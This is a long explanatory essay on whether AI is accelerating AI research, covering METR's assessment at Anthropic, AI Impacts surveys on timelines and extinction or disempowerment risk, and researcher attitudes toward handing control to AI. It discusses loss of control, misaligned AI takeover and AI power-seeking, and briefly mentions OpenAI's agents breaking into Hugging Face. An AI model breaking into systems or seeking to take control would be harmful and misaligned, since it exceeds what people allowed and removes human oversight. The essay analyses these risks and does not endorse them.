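
In another Anthropic project, agents investigated whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100 percent meant doing as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 combined hours and about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

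AI's ability to choose what to do is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but Anthropic would have lost a lot by letting it make all the decisions.

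Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, this test comes closer than any of the others to the work an automated researcher would have to do.

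Other results are also mixed. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. However, workshops are usually easier to get into than the conference itself. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

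### Has AI progress become faster?

If AI had greatly accelerated AI research, AI systems should be improving faster than before. Until the autumn of 2026, there were good reasons to doubt this. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. If the speed of progress had doubled, the rate would have been closer to 28.

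Ramez Naam made a similar case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that success rates on its researchers' requests are generally rising. The company acknowledges that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as its measures of agents' activity. For instance, its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had many more computers.

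Anthropic has set itself a threshold, described in Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safety published with the model in September, also found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI.

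By then METR was examining Anthropic's internal data, working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

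This seems to conflict with the steady growth on Epoch's index. Part of the explanation is that METR saw the scores of three models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. That can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had already estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest of these models. The two indexes also contain different tests. Benjamin Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's has more coding and other tasks for agents, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Epoch's trend also follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts out behind can speed up without changing the trend.

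Something other than AI could have caused the acceleration. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR attributes about 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end. METR's central estimate is therefore slightly below Anthropic's threshold and doesn't clearly contradict what the company said in September.

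Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. METR also says its estimate might be too high, because the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

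There are also reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they let it use their models for free. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

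Within days, Anthropic changed its position and told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The filing bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says Anthropic doesn't think that model met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is partly a forecast. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating, but misleading them in a regulatory filing is a legal risk.

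A twofold speed-up is large, but much smaller than the 12-fold gain that staff report for themselves. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration. The rest makes sense if researchers still have to wait for computers, training runs and one another. Anthropic already has one such delay, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

A doubled pace does not amount to an intelligence explosion either. It could be a one-off gain from good coding agents, or an early stage of the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues thought AI was still too weak to produce. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR said AI was speeding up research at Anthropic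 mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a 30 November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI systems still could not build their own successors but might soon manage it.

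## What do AI researchers expect?

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and his forecast is only one person's. To find out what AI researchers in general expect, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four large surveys since 2016.

### Who answered, and when they expect human-level machines

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded in 2023, 15 percent of those reached.

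AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of the answers after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

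In each survey, some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
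|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the forecasts in the last two columns should be close. In 2024 they were 56 years apart, so quoting only one gives an incomplete picture of what researchers expect. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or they may become more cautious because the occupation question makes them consider particular jobs.

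Researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task have moved closer in each survey. In 2016 they gave a 50 percent chance of this happening within 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they gave the same chance within 18 years. Most of the change came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also gives some respondents a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems do nearly all research and development. Better AI will then speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster", or over ten times as fast. Respondents choose a range for the probability that the argument is broadly correct. Other questions ask what will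 happen within 2 and 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. These are the median answers, the ones in the middle when all the answers are put in order:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
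| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, but put the chance of explosive progress within two years at only one in five. These answers are compatible because the argument allows up to five years and says only that the loop "could" cause explosive progress. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial probability.

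The questions are about technology in general, so the answers are probably lower than they would be for AI alone. A researcher might be confident that AI would quickly improve AI and still doubt that drug trials or power station construction would speed up tenfold. Chan and colleagues write that even machines far better than people at everything might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

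These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier. Researchers had seen new evidence about when such machines would arrive, from ChatGPT and its successors, but very little about what would happen afterwards.

Two other answers from 2023 suggest doubts about a software-driven explosion in particular. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that various inputs to AI had been half as large over the previous decade. They thought that progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and that halving researcher effort would have been among the least harmful changes. If they were right, a huge number of AI researchers without more computers might achieve less than the simple model predicts. But so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues think some misunderstood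 the question.

AI Impacts also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over. Computing and mathematics was the most common category of answer. Chan and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that AI companies may automate AI research before most other work. The respondents know the work well, but most people find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's job than their own. In 2023, the respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. Less than three years later, the automated system that Chan and colleagues mention had got a paper through peer review, though only at a workshop.

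In the first days of October 2026, a more recent survey by the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about recursive self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 percent thought AI could already do it. Another 21.4 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 percent said it would never happen. The survey used a fairly undemanding definition, under which a system had to help create a better version of itself that could then continue the process with little human involvement. With so small a sample, the 26 percent figure could easily be off by eight points in either direction, even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random.

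### Forecasts of extinction or disempowerment

The most widely quoted question in the AI Impacts surveys is about the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents this question and others a version limited to the next 100 years or one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, in which they divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad.

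| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects are extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about AI advances has a mean more than three times its median. To see how this can happen, suppose that eleven researchers give these answers, in percent:

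0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 75

The median is the sixth answer, 5 percent. The 11 answers add up to 178, so the mean is about 16.2 percent. The two most worried researchers account for 125 of the 178 points. If the most worried one had said 100 instead of 75, the mean would have risen to 18.5 percent and the median would have stayed the same.

The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who wants a single probability and doesn't know which researchers to trust, because it gives some weight to the chance that the most worried ones are right. However, newspapers that report "AI researchers see a 16 percent chance" make it sound as if most researchers gave an answer close to 16 percent.

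In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the main question doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean only rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. If one of the invented researchers who said 5 percent had said 10 instead, the median would have doubled while the mean rose by less than half a point. AI researchers probably became more worried between 2023 and 2024, but not twice as worried.

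When AI Impacts combined the three direct versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. These are still the latest figures, but they are old for this subject. Respondents answered before Anthropic released Claude Code and well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

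AI Impacts asks researchers for a single probability that covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, but people often leave out part of the question when they quote the answers. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI, an institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes the median view as something like a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". But somebody who thought extinction had a 1 percent chance and permanent disempowerment a 9 percent chance would also have answered 10 percent. Nobody can therefore tell from these surveys how many researchers expect people to die out and how many expect them to live on without power.

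In 2023, 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, though almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one. AI Impacts also asked about 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave at least even odds to every trait except taking actions to gain power.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

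The most serious criticism of the surveys is that small changes in wording produce large changes in the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible by certain years. The combined forecast was 17 years for the first half and 34 for the second, though both were in effect answering the same question.

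The extinction questions have a similar problem. Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers. As a group, though, they seem to have found a disaster more likely when the question described how it would happen.

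The answers to the broader question give reason to doubt the means in particular. Largely the same people gave an average of 9 percent when they divided probability among all the possible outcomes, and about 16.6 percent across the three direct questions. People may forget how many other things could happen when they are asked only about a catastrophe. In other research that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

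AI Impacts replies that the medians have been fairly stable. Its *FAQ* responds to the complaint that only some of the participants answered any particular extinction question. Everyone who completed the survey estimated the chance of something like extinction in two ways, and the 2023 medians were 5 or 10 percent across all four wordings. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about them little. So the estimates probably wouldn't fall sharply if respondents thought for longer. But Grace and colleagues point out that people who are already frightened of AI may think about it more, so the extra thought may not be what raised their estimates.

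These replies are enough to conclude that many AI researchers don't regard the risk as negligible, but not to treat 10 percent as a measurement like the failure rate of a bridge.

The researchers who answer may also not be typical. On every direct question AI Impacts asked in 2023, at least 41 percent of respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more. If every researcher who didn't respond would have given a probability below 10 percent, the true proportion would be only about 6 percent. That assumption is extreme, but with a 15 percent response rate, the survey alone can't rule it out.

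To avoid a skewed sample, AI Impacts kept the invitations vague, so that people who cared about extinction would have no special reason to accept, and offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a skewed sample less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two researchers with the same kind of job in the same country can have very different opinions about AI.

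AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent the researchers closest to the most advanced systems, because AI Impacts finds participants through their publications and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. It's hard to say which way this skews the results. In 2023, academics and people in industry had the same median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent, but "industry" includes many firms that don't build leading models. Respondents from Asian universities had a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those from North America and Europe.

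Finally, knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Grace and colleagues know of no evidence that their participants are unusually good forecasters, and they offer the surveys as one piece of evidence to combine with others. If people forecast well, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. But the surveys' date for a 50 percent chance that AI can do every task has changed three times, and each time it moved earlier. Three revisions aren't many, and the first was only a year, but they suggest that respondents underestimated how quickly AI would advance.

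IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute obtained an estimate of about 3 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. This is lower than AI Impacts' figures, but it leaves out disempowerment and everything after 2100. People with good forecasting records have sometimes expected faster progress than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of predictions, gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

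### Why so few call it their greatest worry

A British survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict all this. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Some people conclude that the alarm over AI comes from a tiny minority.

A researcher can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. Suppose Priya, who works on medical AI, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or disempowerment. She also thinks AI is certain to flood the internet with convincing lies, and has already started to. When AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, she says 10 percent, which puts her in the half of researchers who answered 10 percent or more. When another survey asks for her main concern, she says disinformation. If every researcher thought as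 Priya does, the first survey would have a median of 10 percent and nobody in the second would mention extinction.

AI Impacts' respondents seem to hold a similar view. In 2024, 83 percent said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while only 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace and colleagues note that these ratings reflect both how likely a problem is and how bad it would be, so a nearly certain problem can outrank a much worse but less likely one.

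Asking people to name only one worry also gives almost every risk a low score when the list is long. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts, including policy advisers and AI researchers, to choose their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent. If the experts had each been allowed one choice and had spread their choices evenly, every risk would have got about 4 percent. Yet IDM reports that the same panel thought 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, meaning something far short of extinction, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The panel could therefore consider a risk fairly likely even if few members would name it as their top worry.

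Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 people in the Cybernews survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. But the danger they chose most often for the next ten years was malicious use by humans (37.9 percent). Another 28.2 percent chose effects on society, such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power.

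The British result still shows that most AI researchers don't spend their days worrying about extinction, although the AI Impacts figures alone might suggest they do. Some also think the risk is small. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, and TVW quotes his view that the "capture and centralized control" of AI is the biggest danger.

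### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Surveys show how many people hold a view but rarely why. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers about automated AI research. The 25, out of 182 people invited, included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

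Academics are cautious partly because of their field's history. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes a meeting less than ten years earlier between academics and futurists, people who speculate about the long-term future. A young woman sat down beside the author and immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics disliked such questions. AI researchers had twice lost funding and respect, in periods known as "AI winters", after making extravagant promises they couldn't keep, so they had learned to value solid results over predictions. The futurists had to argue from very abstract ideas because there were no systems to point to.

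The author thinks academics are still a bit more cautious, but that much less speculation is necessary now that AI can already do so much. In earlier research, people often learned that an impressive ability required less general intelligence than they'd thought. More recently, they have been surprised by how well some approaches work. The caution that served academics well for decades could therefore make them slow to recognize a real change.

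Researchers at AI companies have evidence that academics lack, because they use models before the public does and can see how much of their own work these models take over. If the 17 interviewees are right about secrecy, this gap will grow. But company researchers might also be too credulous. People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join a leading AI company, and having colleagues who all expect the same thing makes it seem more obvious. The trials with software developers also showed that people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them.

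The interviews are better evidence that concern about automated research exists at several leading companies and universities than of how common it is. Twenty of the 25 participants shared the concern, but that doesn't mean 80 percent of leading AI researchers do. Even a random sample of 25 would leave a range of roughly 60 to 90 percent, and this one wasn't random. People who think an intelligence explosion is nonsense have little reason to spend an hour discussing it. If none of the 157 people who didn't take part shared the concern, the proportion among those invited would be 11 percent.

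Field had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He found that they broadly saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they might not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many didn't know the arguments. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that resources and survival are useful for many goals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

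Some sceptics would probably change their minds if they read more, as supporters of AI safety research may conclude from this. But people who find the subject silly don't read about it, so their scepticism may explain why they know little about it. To find out whether the arguments persuade people, somebody would have to teach them to randomly chosen experts and compare those experts' views with the views of experts who weren't taught them.

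AI Impacts probably reaches too few people at the leading companies to show what they think about extinction, and the other evidence is mostly anecdotal. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't a representative sample, with safety staff over-represented. Safety staff probably think extinction is more likely than their colleagues do, since they chose to work on preventing it.

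### What 22 experts agreed to say together

Chan and colleagues provide another kind of evidence about expert opinion, because all 22 of them put their names to the same claims. Besides Pachocki and Clark, they include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton. Several others are not AI researchers, including the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek.

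Their firmest prediction is that AI systems are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years. They say people should take seriously the possibility that AI will do all of it in that time. They also mention an extrapolation in which, by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects that take months, but they call such extrapolations tentative.

They are more guarded about whether automation would lead to an intelligence explosion. They claim that preliminary evidence suggests it could, and that there is a coherent account of how it could happen that fits what is known. They don't give a probability or a date, and they don't present their calculation of a tenfold speed-up as a forecast. They believe that AI doesn't yet improve research enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

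This claim is weaker than its famous authors might make it seem. A survey respondent who gave the argument for an explosion a 30 percent chance of being right could sign it, and so could one who gave it 90 percent, which is partly why 22 people could agree on the text. So we can't tell from the paper whether Hinton thinks an explosion is more likely than Clark does, or whether the median author is more confident than the median researcher who answered the AI Impacts survey.

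The authors agree that the possibility is serious enough for governments to act now. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to consider letting independent auditors examine new systems before a company uses them internally. They also want governments to develop ways of slowing or limiting automated research, and to prepare in case it outpaces them. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that such rules would restrict, so their support is some evidence that they are sincere, though the message may also appeal to investors.

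The paper leaves much about the consequences open. AI might become far better than people at mathematics or hacking long before it was better at everything else, which would give society more time to respond. It might also speed up safety work along with everything else. In computer security, defenders could use AI to keep pace with attackers, but in biology a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each person. The paper doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI. It also acknowledges that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to know when one has begun.

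## How many AI researchers would accept being replaced?

Nobody knows how many AI researchers would accept being replaced by machines. Thousands of them have been asked in surveys how likely AI is to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, but no survey seems to have included a question about whether that would be acceptable or good. The available evidence, from private conversations, journalism and public statements, shows that some would accept even human extinction and suggests that they are a small minority. Many more might accept a future in which people live comfortably while machines make the decisions.

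### Why forecasts can't fill the gap

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Many wanted to know why anyone would race to build a technology that could destroy us. The odds aren't evidence that the builders would accept extinction. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of it may hate the idea and keep working because she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals.

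The surveys also give respondents no way to say that they approve of humanity being replaced. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes a five-part question about long-run effects. The best category is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. This wording classes extinction as extremely bad without asking respondents whether they agree.

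Suppose Tomás, a robot learning researcher, thinks there is a 30 percent chance that machines will replace humanity, and he thinks this would be wonderful. If a survey asks him for the probability of human extinction or disempowerment, he will say 30 percent, and so will a colleague who thinks replacement is equally likely but dreads it. On the five-part question, he could follow the label and put his 30 percent under "extremely bad", or he could follow his own values and put it under "extremely good", which would make him look like an optimist about humanity's future.

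People like Tomás might partly explain why the 2023 average for extremely bad outcomes was about 7.6 points lower than the average on the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. But they can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If they gave replacement a 50 percent chance on average and put none of that under "extremely bad", they would have to make up about 15 percent of all respondents to produce it. Most of the gap more likely comes from the way people answer questions about probability, or from respondents who consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad.

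Some people don't count a handover to machines as disempowerment. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working to prevent human extinction and similar disasters, asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another excluded futures in which people choose to hand power to a successor species that shares much of what we value, although AIs would then be in charge.

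Suppose two people each see a 20 percent chance that machines will seize power and a 20 percent chance that people will deliberately hand it to machines that share their values. If only one of them counts the handover as disempowerment, that person will put the chance of disempowerment at 40 percent and the other will put it at 20 percent. A low estimate can therefore come from someone who thinks replacement is quite likely and doesn't object to it.

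The organisers published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell how many respondents read the question this way. Neither of the two said such a future would be good. People who run organisations devoted to preventing catastrophe are not typical AI researchers. One reader complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from a single school of thought, which he guessed accounts for about 30 percent of the thinking on the subject.

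Respondents at the summit also rated whether their community should put more resources into preventing particular risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong aims, and +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The question was about where additional effort should go, so the lower score does not mean that respondents were indifferent to being replaced.

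A survey that asked researchers whether they approve of being replaced would have to describe the successor. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds AI successors more acceptable if they are clearly distinct individuals, and discusses whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. A researcher might welcome successors with these traits but be horrified by a machine that covered the planet in factories.

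The survey would also have to specify whether transformed humans count as humans. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, as long as the posthumans are extensions of themselves. Someone who hopes to upload their mind to a computer could truthfully answer no when asked if machines should replace humanity, but yes when asked if digital minds should take over from biological ones.

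### Estimates from private conversations

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2024 that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, seemed okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

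AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attributes two further estimates to Critch: about 5 percent of AI professionals think humanity should embrace extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10 percent are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior. The groups could overlap, so the total could be anywhere from 10 to 15 percent, which is at or above the top of the range he gave in 2024.

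The main problem with Critch's tally is that the developers he talked to weren't a random sample. If he had spoken to 300 developers chosen at random and 15 of them had held the view, his estimate of 5 percent would probably be within about 2.5 points of the truth. But suppose that only 2 percent of developers accept extinction, and that they are three times as likely as other developers to discuss it with Critch, perhaps because they enjoy arguing with someone who disagrees. Then almost 6 percent of the people he discussed it with would accept extinction.

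The estimate could also be too low, because people who hold this view have reasons to hide it. AI Frontiers describes the case of Michael Druggan, who posted opinions on X that it classes as successionist while working for Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Shortly afterwards, he announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". A case like this could make other employees careful about sharing such views. Developers might tell Critch more in private than they would tell their employers, but those who knew that he opposed successionism might still hide their views from him.

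Critch's tally is good evidence that he has met more than one or two AI developers who accept human extinction, but weak evidence about whether the share of developers who do is nearer 1 percent or 10 percent. It also leaves out people who would object to extinction but accept living under machine rule.

People who would let AI direct humanity's future may be much more common than people who would accept human extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes what she heard in her first three weeks in San Francisco. She had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she thinks this view is uncommon and that most people want humanity to survive. She more often heard people describe success as a future in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI, an idea known as "handoverism".

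A man who builds AI at one of the big companies is resigned to being replaced. He told Teslo that permanent rule by AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, was not his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see any other once superintelligence arrived. He thought it was much better than everybody dying.

Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies accepts some version of a handover to AI (Parekh, 2026, *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*). She thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. She formed these impressions when she had only just arrived, and they don't separate people who welcome a handover from people who are resigned to one.

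| Source of the estimate | Group | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch in 2024 | AI developers | Okay with causing human extinction for other goals | Over 1%, maybe up to 10% |
| Critch, according to AI Frontiers | AI professionals | Embrace extinction because AI will be fitter | About 5% |
| Critch, according to AI Frontiers | AI professionals | Comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior | About 10% |
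| Teslo, according to Parekh | AI safety community outside the companies | Welcome a handover to AI, or are resigned to it | 30–40% |

Handoverists put human interests first, but they think that putting machines in charge might serve those interests best. Whether this counts as accepting replacement depends on the terms of the handover. The essayist Scott Alexander, who finds handoverism plausible, distinguishes it from successionism, which he defines as the view that AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests. He says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

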